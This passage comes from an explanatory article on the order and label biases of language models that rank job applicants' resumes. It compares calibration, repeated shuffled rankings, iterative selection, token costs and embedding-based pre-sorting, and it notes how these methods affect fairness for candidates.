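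The experiments used search results, not resumes. On five general web-search benchmarks, CapCal raised the average NDCG@10 of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 0.499 to 0.549. On five specialised benchmarks, the average rose from 0.297 to 0.356. Qwen3-8B gained less, about 0.020 on the general benchmarks and 0.012 on the specialised ones. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.002 and 0.021, and its accuracy fell on two of the ten benchmarks.

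The paper's text reports gains of more than ten points for the smallest model on Climate-FEVER and the second version of MS MARCO, a web-search collection, but its results show gains of at most 4.6 and 6.0 points, respectively. Only ArguAna, a collection of arguments, had a gain above ten points, from 0.110 to 0.245.

CapCal had mixed results on models fine-tuned for ranking. On the five web-search benchmarks, it improved a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B every time but slightly lowered RankZephyr's accuracy on four. RankZephyr had trained on shuffled passages and was already accurate, so it may have had little bias left to correct.

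The choice of placeholder also matters more than the researchers suggest. They tried eight versions, including blank spaces, random text and a copy of the first passage, and concluded that all of them improved on the uncorrected model. But on one of the five web-search benchmarks, six of the eight lowered the model's accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 points. If the estimated preference reflected only the labels and positions, it should not depend so much on the placeholder. Ok and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from prompts without content made classification worse.

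Resumes would make the choice of placeholder harder. Replacing each of 15 full resumes with a four-word sentence would remove almost all the text between the job posting and the last label. If the bias depends on that distance, short placeholders would miss part of it. Placeholders as long as the resumes would preserve the distance but roughly double the text the model has to process, whereas short ones would add only a few per cent.

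CapCal and the other two corrections need the probabilities of all the labels, even when CapCal uses short placeholders. Du and Liu therefore could not calibrate GLM-4-Plus, which returned only written rankings.

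## Ranking the same list several times

An employer whose model returns only written rankings can still reduce order effects by submitting the same resumes in several orders and combining the results. A candidate who benefits from being listed first in one order loses that advantage in the next. Unlike calibration, this method doesn't require estimating the bias, so it can work even if the bias varies between vacancies.

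### Three candidates in three orders

Suppose Evans, Lopez and Young apply for a job. On merit alone, the model would give Lopez 6 points, Young 5 and Evans 4. But it also adds 1.5 points to one resume, either the first in the list (position bias) or the one labelled A (token bias). The employer rotates the list so that each candidate appears once in each position. The table shows the resulting rankings, with initials for the names.

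| Order in the prompt | Bonus for first place | Bonus for A, candidates keep their labels | Bonus for A, labels reassigned from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, Lopez, Young | L, E, Y | L, E, Y | L, E, Y |
| Lopez, Young, Evans | L, Y, E | L, E, Y | L, Y, E |
| Young, Evans, Lopez | Y, L, E | L, E, Y | Y, L, E |
| Combined | L, Y, E | L, E, Y | L, Y, E |

With position bias, two of the three rankings contain a mistake, but the average ranks put the candidates in the right order, with Lopez at 1.33, Young at 2 and Evans at 2.67. With token bias, the result depends on how the software assigns the labels. If Evans is A in every run, all three rankings contain the same mistake, so the combined ranking does too. If the software labels each new list A, B, C from the top, each candidate is A once and the combined ranking is correct.

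Rotation leaves one imbalance, because neighbours mostly stay in the same relative order. Evans comes before Lopez in two of the three lists, and in a list of 15, each candidate would come before the next one in 14 of the 15 rotations. This could matter if the model uses earlier resumes as context for later ones. Also running each rotation in reverse would correct the imbalance.

A version that takes less computation ranks only the original list and its reverse. This evens out an advantage that declines steadily from first place to last, but does little about the bias of a model like GLM-4-Plus, which did better with matches near either end. Reversing the list would move the first and last candidates from one favored position to another and leave the eighth of 15 in the same place.

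### Two rules for combining rankings

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rank 20 films or video games three times, shuffling the list each time, and merged the results. This method, which they call bootstrapping, improved accuracy on both datasets, though they show the gains only in a graph. Later researchers describe the merging rule as a Borda count, which adds up each item's ranks and puts the lowest total first.

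Permutation self-consistency, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, introduced, also shuffles the list but uses the Kemeny rule. This rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with all the others:

$$\bar\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{r=1}^{m}d(\sigma,\sigma_r)$$

Here σ<sub>*r*</sub> is the ranking from run *r*, *m* is the number of runs, and *d* counts the pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders.

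The Borda count and the Kemeny rule can put different candidates first. Suppose three runs return Lopez, Young, Evans and two return Young, Evans, Lopez. Young's ranks add up to 8 and Lopez's to 9, so the Borda count puts Young first. The Kemeny rule puts Lopez first, because Lopez ranks above each of the others in three of the five runs.

Tang and colleagues combined 20 runs per list. In the test closest to ranking resumes, GPT-4 ordered 20 search passages in one prompt. When the passages came from a strong search engine, combining runs raised GPT-4's NDCG@10 from 73.2 to 76.9 on one benchmark and from 72.0 to 78.5 on another. Across all passage tests, accuracy improved in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the three exceptions involved RankVicuna, which probably had less order bias to remove because its training included shuffled lists.

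Five runs produced about two thirds of the improvement on average, so an employer may not need twenty. The exact rule for combining the rankings also seems to matter little, since reciprocal rank fusion, another common method, achieved 93.5% of the Kemeny rule's gain.

Tang and colleagues also prove that their method finds the true ranking given enough runs, but the proof assumes that the model's mistakes are random once the list is shuffled. Shuffling cannot correct a mistake that the model makes in every order, such as undervaluing an unfamiliar qualification.

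### Results from newer models

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can also gain from repetition. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models pick the most factual of several answers. Combining the results from seven orders of the same answers raised accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 86.3% to 89.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method combines the models' scores and expressions of uncertainty as well as their ranks, so ranks alone might have produced a smaller gain.

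Repetition has made smaller models' rankings more consistent but not much more accurate. In their 2026 study of preference consistency, Bito and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on lists of 25 films or books. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and dataset. Kendall's τ measures how well rankings of the same list agree when the starting order changes.

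| Method | Runs per list | τ | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 0.633 | 0.182 |
| Shuffled runs, Borda count | 3 | 0.752 | 0.186 |
| Iterative selection with reshuffling | 25 | 0.809 | 0.182 |
| STELLA, adapted for lists | up to 10 | 0.109 | 0.187 |

A τ of 0.633 means that two rankings put about 18% of pairs in opposite orders. Combining three shuffled runs reduced this to 12%, but accuracy rose by only 0.004. STELLA, which combines several runs with an estimate of the model's position bias, had the highest average accuracy, but it ranked the same list very differently each time. So more runs don't guarantee a stable ranking if the method combines them badly.

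Training can make rankings more stable than repetition does. In the InvariRank experiments, Bito and colleagues found that shuffled runs of untuned models reached a τ of 0.63 to 0.73. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models were more stable than that in a single run, and with InvariRank they were far more stable.

Averaging can also make a ranking worse by some measures. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Wenzhang Du (2026) combined rankings from four shuffled orders, using two 7-billion-parameter models, and measured how closely the visibility of popular and less popular items matched their relevance. With both models, the combined rankings matched relevance more closely than a single run on films, but less closely on short videos. Each item kept its label in every order, so any token bias remained, but the experiment doesn't show whether that caused the worse results.

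Du's results also show that disagreement between the rankings from the first two orders poorly predicted disagreement among those from four new orders, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28. An employer who tries to save money by running two orders, and adding more only when their rankings disagree, could therefore miss lists whose rankings would change in another order.

### Choosing one candidate at a time

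In iterative selection, the model picks only the best candidate, who is then removed from the list, and this repeats until nobody is left. Bito, Ren and He (2025) introduced this method as RISE in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* and tested it with Llama 3.3 70B. The τ between rankings of a list and its reverse rose from 0.47 to 0.69 for lists of 30 films and from 0.47 to 0.65 for lists of 30 books.

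The effect on accuracy differed between the datasets. With 30 candidates, NDCG@5 rose from 0.40 to 0.45 for films but fell from 0.52 to 0.42 for books. Asking for three or five items at a time took fewer runs but reduced both consistency and accuracy in the test with 20 films.

Removing candidates does not cancel position bias on its own. A model that always chose the first resume would return the list in its input order. The 2026 version shuffles the remaining candidates after each choice, so that model's ranking would be random. The choices must also be made one at a time, because each depends on the last, whereas software can submit several shuffled lists at once.

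### Recovering weak preferences with a higher temperature

If a model always chooses the first of two resumes, testing both orders produces a tie and doesn't show which resume the model prefers. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend submitting both orders many times at a higher temperature, because the added randomness lets a weak preference show up in the share of wins. A resume that wins 80% of the time has a clearer lead than one that wins 60%.

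Detecting a preference of 62.5%, as in their example with values of 5 and 5.1, requires about 120 answers for an 80% chance of a significant result. For one pair of average HRT resumes, that is 334,000 tokens. If the answer is a single label, an employer with access to the model's probabilities could avoid most of these runs, because first-token scoring directly gives the probability that repeated answers only estimate. Neither approach helps much when the candidate in one position wins almost every time, even at temperature 1.

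Tang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 0.75 made little difference to their combined rankings, and that higher temperatures reduced accuracy when the models put sentences in order. This is consistent with the advice for close pairs, because shuffling a long list twenty times already produces varied answers, whereas two resumes can be shown in only two orders.

Yin and colleagues also suggest using the order effect as a signal. If the winner changes when two resumes swap places, software could send the pair to a recruiter instead of picking one. They add that a strong preference for first place may mean that both candidates are good, and a preference for second place that both are weak. An employer would have to check this for its own model, because the three models they tested switched between these preferences at different levels of candidate quality.

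### What repetition costs

Du and Liu object that repeated shuffling is expensive when the texts are long, and Qiao and colleagues make a similar point about large or real-time systems. The table gives the cost for 15 candidates at HRT's average lengths, excluding instructions and the model's answers. The last column assumes that the system caches the job posting, processing it once and reusing the result in later prompts.

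| Method | Prompts | Input tokens | New tokens with the posting cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 18,600 | 18,600 |
| Two orders | 2 | 37,100 | 36,800 |
| Five orders | 5 | 92,800 | 91,400 |
| Iterative selection | 14 | 149,400 | 144,800 |
| All 15 rotations | 15 | 278,400 | 273,500 |
| Twenty shuffles | 20 | 371,200 | 364,600 |
| Pointwise scoring | 15 | 23,500 | 18,600 |

Two listwise runs cost 58% more than pointwise scoring, so an employer who repeats the ranking even once to reduce order effects loses the saving that Du and Liu give as a reason for ranking the whole list.

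Caching removes even the saving from a single run, because both formats then process the posting once and each resume once. This requires the posting to come before the resumes in the prompt, as it does in Du and Liu's. Caching saves little when the employer ranks the same list again in a different order. An ordinary model's representation of a resume depends on the text before it, so the model has to process nearly all the resumes again.

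The comparison depends on the length of the texts. For *N* candidates, a posting of *g* tokens and resumes of *r* tokens each, *m* listwise runs use fewer tokens than uncached pointwise scoring only if

$$m<\frac{N(g+r)}{g+Nr}$$

For HRT, the limit is 1.27 runs, so ranking the list uses fewer tokens than scoring candidates separately only if it is done once. If the resumes were short profiles of 44 tokens, as in JobRec, and the posting had 402 tokens, ranking 15 candidates in six orders would still use fewer tokens than scoring them separately.

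With full resumes, the only argument for listwise ranking is therefore accuracy. GLM-4-Plus was slightly more accurate on HRT when it ranked the whole list, but nobody has tested how much accuracy would improve if the list were ranked again in a second order. If a model is no more accurate when it compares candidates, an employer would do better to score them separately, which avoids position bias without any repetition. The form of the score also matters, since Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail judgements did.

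A compromise is to score all 15 candidates separately and then rank only the top four in four rotations. This would take about 44,300 tokens without caching, fewer than ranking the full list in three different orders, and would limit comparisons to the candidates most likely to get an interview. However, an error in the first stage could exclude a good candidate from the second.

### Fixed, random and averaged orders

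Shuffling a list once and averaging over several shuffles have different effects. One shuffle gives every candidate the same chance of the favoured place, but it doesn't make the ranking more accurate. Yin and colleagues note that it only randomises which option benefits. In the example with Evans, Lopez and Young, a randomly chosen rotation would produce a mistake two times out of three, while combining all three rotations produced no mistakes.

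Averaging each candidate's rank over several shuffles reduces the error from position bias. If a position simply adds to or subtracts from a candidate's rank, the typical error is divided by the square root of the number of independent shuffles. About 58% of it remains after three shuffles, 45% after five and 22% after twenty. A full set of rotations would remove such an effect completely, because every candidate spends one run in each position.

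A single shuffle is still much better than alphabetical order for people who apply for many jobs. In an alphabetical list with 14 random competitors, an applicant whose surname comes before those of 95% of other applicants would be first 49% of the time, or in about 15 of 30 applications. Someone with a surname in the middle of the alphabetical ranking would be first about once in 16,000 lists. With a new shuffle for each vacancy, both would be first about twice in 30 applications.

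When candidates are listed alphabetically, the position the model favours determines which surnames benefit. Roy and colleagues' models favoured the last position in the list, which would help candidates whose surnames come late in the alphabet. A model that neglects the middle of the list would disadvantage candidates whose surnames place them there. Applying elsewhere would not help disadvantaged candidates if other employers used the same model and also sorted by name. Because the distribution of surnames differs between ethnic groups, some groups could also be disadvantaged more than others.

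To solve this problem, the software has to draw a new random order for each vacancy. Hiding the names from the model would not be enough if the software still sorted the resumes by surname. Sorting by account number would not work either, even if the platform had assigned the numbers at random, because an applicant with a low number would come near the top of every list.

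## Sorting the resumes before the model reads them

If a model favours the top of the list, an employer can put the most promising candidates there. Du and Liu do this with a pre-ranker, a program that uses little compute to sort the resumes before the language model reads them. This leaves the position bias in place but tries to make it favour the right candidate. The method needs only one run of the language model. It also needs no access to the model's probabilities, so Du and Liu could use it with GLM-4-Plus, which they could not calibrate.

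The pre-ranker relies on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words in such a way that words with similar uses have similar numbers. It averages the embeddings of the words in the job posting, does the same for each resume, and calculates the cosine similarity between the posting and each resume:

$$\mathrm{sim}(g,c)=\frac{\bar e_g\cdot\bar e_c}{\lVert\bar e_g\rVert\,\lVert\bar e_c\rVert}$$

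Here $\bar e_g$ and $\bar e_c$ are the averages for the posting *g* and the resume *c*. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for a sales posting, (2, 1) for the sales manager's resume and (1, 3) for an accountant's. The resumes' similarities to the posting would be 0.99 and 0.60, so the sales manager would go above the accountant.

An average ignores word order, so someone who managed a sales director looks much like someone who was managed by one. A decisive qualification is also only a few words in a resume of more than a thousand tokens, so it has little effect on the average. The method is probably better at telling occupations apart than at choosing between two sales managers. This suits HRT, where the competitors are random, but the method would help less with a shortlist.

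### Results with and without calibration

The table gives the MRR on HRT for lists of 15.

| Ranker | No correction | Pre-ranker | Calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.7781 | 0.7870 | – | – |
| ChatGLM3-6B, untuned | 0.2276 | 0.3864 | 0.2303 | 0.3975 |
| L3TR-minus | 0.7682 | 0.8054 | 0.8245 | 0.8303 |
| L3TR | 0.8377 | 0.8381 | 0.8422 | 0.8531 |

Sorting helped the models with the most position bias and did almost nothing for L3TR, whose rankings hardly depend on the order of the list. L3TR-minus gained 0.037 from sorting and 0.056 from calibration. After calibration, sorting added only 0.006.

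GLM-4-Plus gained 0.009 in MRR. The gain may be small partly because this model also favours the end of the list, where the sort puts the least promising candidates. At least one of the uncorrected figures for GLM-4-Plus must also be wrong. With one match per list, the R@1 of 0.6815 and R@5 of 0.8311 allow an NDCG@5 of at most 0.776, but Du and Liu report 0.798. A difference this small is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

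Du and Liu use the last figure in the table, 0.8531, when they compare L3TR with other rankers. They mention only calibration there, but calibration alone gives 0.8422. The other listwise rankers in that comparison ran without the pre-ranker. L3TR would still have come first with neither correction.

Models that rank search results also benefit from sorted input. When Qiao and colleagues shuffled passages that a search engine had sorted, average NDCG@10 fell from 51.6 to 49.8 for FIRST and from 51.1 to 49.8 for RankZephyr. *JointRank* (2025) reports a significant loss of accuracy when GPT-4.1 mini ranked 1,000 shuffled search results in a single prompt.

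Removing the bias worked slightly better than exploiting it, at least for employers who can train their own ranker. L3TR without any correction scored 0.8377, compared with 0.8303 for L3TR-minus with both corrections. In the search experiments, DebiasFirst scored 52.0 on shuffled passages, and FIRST scored 51.6 on sorted ones.

### How good is the pre-ranker alone?

The untuned model's MRR rose by 70%, by far the largest gain. But this model ranks unsorted lists hardly better than chance and strongly favours the label A. If the pre-ranker often puts the match first, the model can score well by choosing A, whatever the resume contains. Some or all of the gain may therefore reflect the pre-ranker's accuracy.

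The obvious control is to score the pre-ranker's own order, without the language model. Du and Liu do not report this score. Yu and colleagues did report it for their embedding model, so they could see that an untuned Qwen3-8B made the resume order worse. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter, because its language-model ranker improved on a strong search engine's own order by only 0.013.

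We can roughly guess the missing number from the priors that Du and Liu estimated before and after sorting. The table shows these priors for four of the 15 labels.

| Ranker and lists | A | B | H | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, unsorted | 0.4739 | 0.0424 | 0.0029 | 0.0211 |
| Untuned, sorted | 0.5168 | 0.0378 | 0.0036 | 0.0155 |
| L3TR-minus, unsorted | 0.0826 | 0.0915 | 0.0750 | 0.0770 |
| L3TR-minus, sorted | 0.3291 | 0.1278 | 0.0501 | 0.0168 |
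| L3TR, unsorted | 0.0563 | 0.0842 | 0.0728 | 0.0756 |
| L3TR, sorted | 0.3133 | 0.1357 | 0.0420 | 0.0121 |

L3TR is accurate and nearly unbiased. If it assigns almost all its probability to the match, its average score for a label is close to the share of lists in which the match has that label. On that assumption, the pre-ranker put the match first in about 31% of the lists and in the top five in about 67%, with an MRR of about 0.48.

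All three estimates are higher than the untuned model's scores on sorted lists, which were an R@1 of 0.228, an R@5 of 0.566 and an MRR of 0.386. The employer might have done better to keep the pre-ranker's order and leave out the language model. A program could have matched the model without reading the resumes. If it always ranked the letters by the untuned model's average scores on sorted lists, starting with A, D, L and B, its MRR would be about 0.45.

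These estimates are uncertain, partly because they come from only 100 lists, with matches that L3TR had seen in training. The pre-ranker was better than estimated if L3TR spread some of its probability evenly over the other candidates, and worse if L3TR gave some of it to unsuitable candidates whom the pre-ranker had also put near the top.

The untuned model also seems to have done more than repeat the letters it was biased toward. If that were all it did, calibration should have returned the MRR to about 0.22, but the MRR after both corrections was 0.3975. The model may have a weak ability to detect when the first resume fits the posting. Its average score for A rose by 0.04 after sorting, about a sixth of the rise for L3TR. Such an ability would barely show in results on unsorted lists, where the matching resume is seldom first.

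### Why sorting conflicts with calibration

Calibration assumes that good candidates are spread evenly over the list, but the pre-ranker sorts them by quality. After sorting, a high average score for A may mean either that the model favours the label A or that the resumes labelled A are better.

For L3TR-minus, the average score for A rose from 0.0826 to 0.3291, an increase of 0.247. L3TR's rose by 0.257, even though it has almost no position bias that sorting could trigger. So most of the increase in both models probably comes from having better candidates in the first position. Dividing by the new average removes this evidence of merit along with the bias.

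The effect on individual scores can be large. In sorted lists, L3TR's prior is 26 times as high for A as for O, whereas in unsorted lists no label's prior is more than about twice another's. Suppose L3TR gives the first candidate 0.60 and the last 0.03. The priors from sorted lists correct these scores to 1.9 and 2.5, which ranks the last candidate above the first, while the priors from unsorted lists correct them to 10.7 and 0.4, which keeps the first candidate well above the last.

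Calibration still improved the rankings of sorted lists. It raised the MRR of L3TR-minus by 0.025, less than half the gain on unsorted lists, as we would expect if the division removed some useful evidence. But it raised the MRR of L3TR by 0.015, more than three times the gain on unsorted lists, which the theory does not predict.

The conflict may have done so little damage partly because an accurate ranker is usually confident. If L3TR gives the first candidate 0.97 and the last 0.001, the corrected scores are 3.1 and 0.08, and the order does not change. The correction is more likely to change the order when scores are close, which is rare in lists with 14 random competitors. The unexpected gain for L3TR may also be partly due to chance.

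An employer can avoid the conflict by estimating the prior on shuffled lists and applying it to sorted ones. Du and Liu had priors from alphabetical lists, which should be nearly as suitable, but they do not report the results of using those priors to correct the scores of sorted lists.

### When the sort helps the wrong person

The pre-ranker works only if it puts good candidates in the positions the model favours. Suppose it lists Lopez, Young and Evans in that order, and the model would again give them 6, 5 and 4 points on merit. If the model adds 2.5 points to whoever comes first, Lopez wins with 8.5 and the ranking is correct. If it adds the points to whoever comes last, as Roy and colleagues' models might, Evans, the weakest candidate, gets the interview with 6.5.

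The search ranker *ResRank* (2026) did best when the most promising passages came first, and reversing them lowered its average score by more than six points. A model that favours the end of the list could lose accuracy in the same way from a best-first sort, and would need the most promising resumes last. An employer therefore has to run a position sweep on its own model before choosing the direction of the sort.

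Even sorting in the right direction can harm a candidate whom the embedding undervalues. Suppose Lopez's resume describes sales work in unusual terms, and the pre-ranker lists Young first, Evans second and Lopez last. Lopez still has the language model's highest score before any position bonus, with 6 points, but the bonus for first place raises Young to 7.5, so the embedding's mistake lowers Lopez's final rank. If the model also leaves Lopez out of a written ranking, software that adds missing candidates in input order will put Lopez last.

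*ResRank* argues that sensitivity to order matters less in practice because search engines already sort their results roughly by relevance. That may be true of average accuracy, but it does not help a candidate in Lopez's position. Sorting could disadvantage someone with an unusual resume in every application, whereas a random order would sometimes put that person first.

Such mistakes can also differ by demographic group. In *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening*, Li, Li and Lu (2023) studied almost the same method as the pre-ranker, except that they summed the word embeddings in each document instead of averaging them, which doesn't change cosine similarity. They found that postings and resumes from the same demographic group could match more closely, and that a person's writing alone revealed their national origin to some extent. If a pre-ranker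 has this bias, a language model that favours candidates listed first will add to it.

Newer embeddings also have this problem. *ConFit v2* (2025), which describes a predecessor of the resume matcher in *CONFIT v3*, reports that adding applicants' gender to the training data widened the gender gap in the matcher's rankings by about 10% with one training method and 6% with another. Men had written 72% of the training resumes. Leaving gender out of the training data would avoid that increase but would not remove every difference in wording between groups.

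An employer that wants the similarity score to count can give it an explicit weight, for example by averaging the pre-ranker's ranking with one that the language model makes from a shuffled list. The employer would then know how much the score counts. If the model instead reads the resumes in the pre-ranker's order, the score's influence depends on how strong the model's position bias is.

Another option is to write the score into the prompt, as *InsertRank* (2025) does with scores from BM25, a search method based on matching words. When the documents were in BM25 order, adding the scores raised average accuracy from 0.334 to 0.345 on one benchmark and from 0.480 to 0.484 on another. When the documents were shuffled, adding the scores helped on the first benchmark but lowered accuracy on the second, so it is not a dependable substitute for sorting the list.
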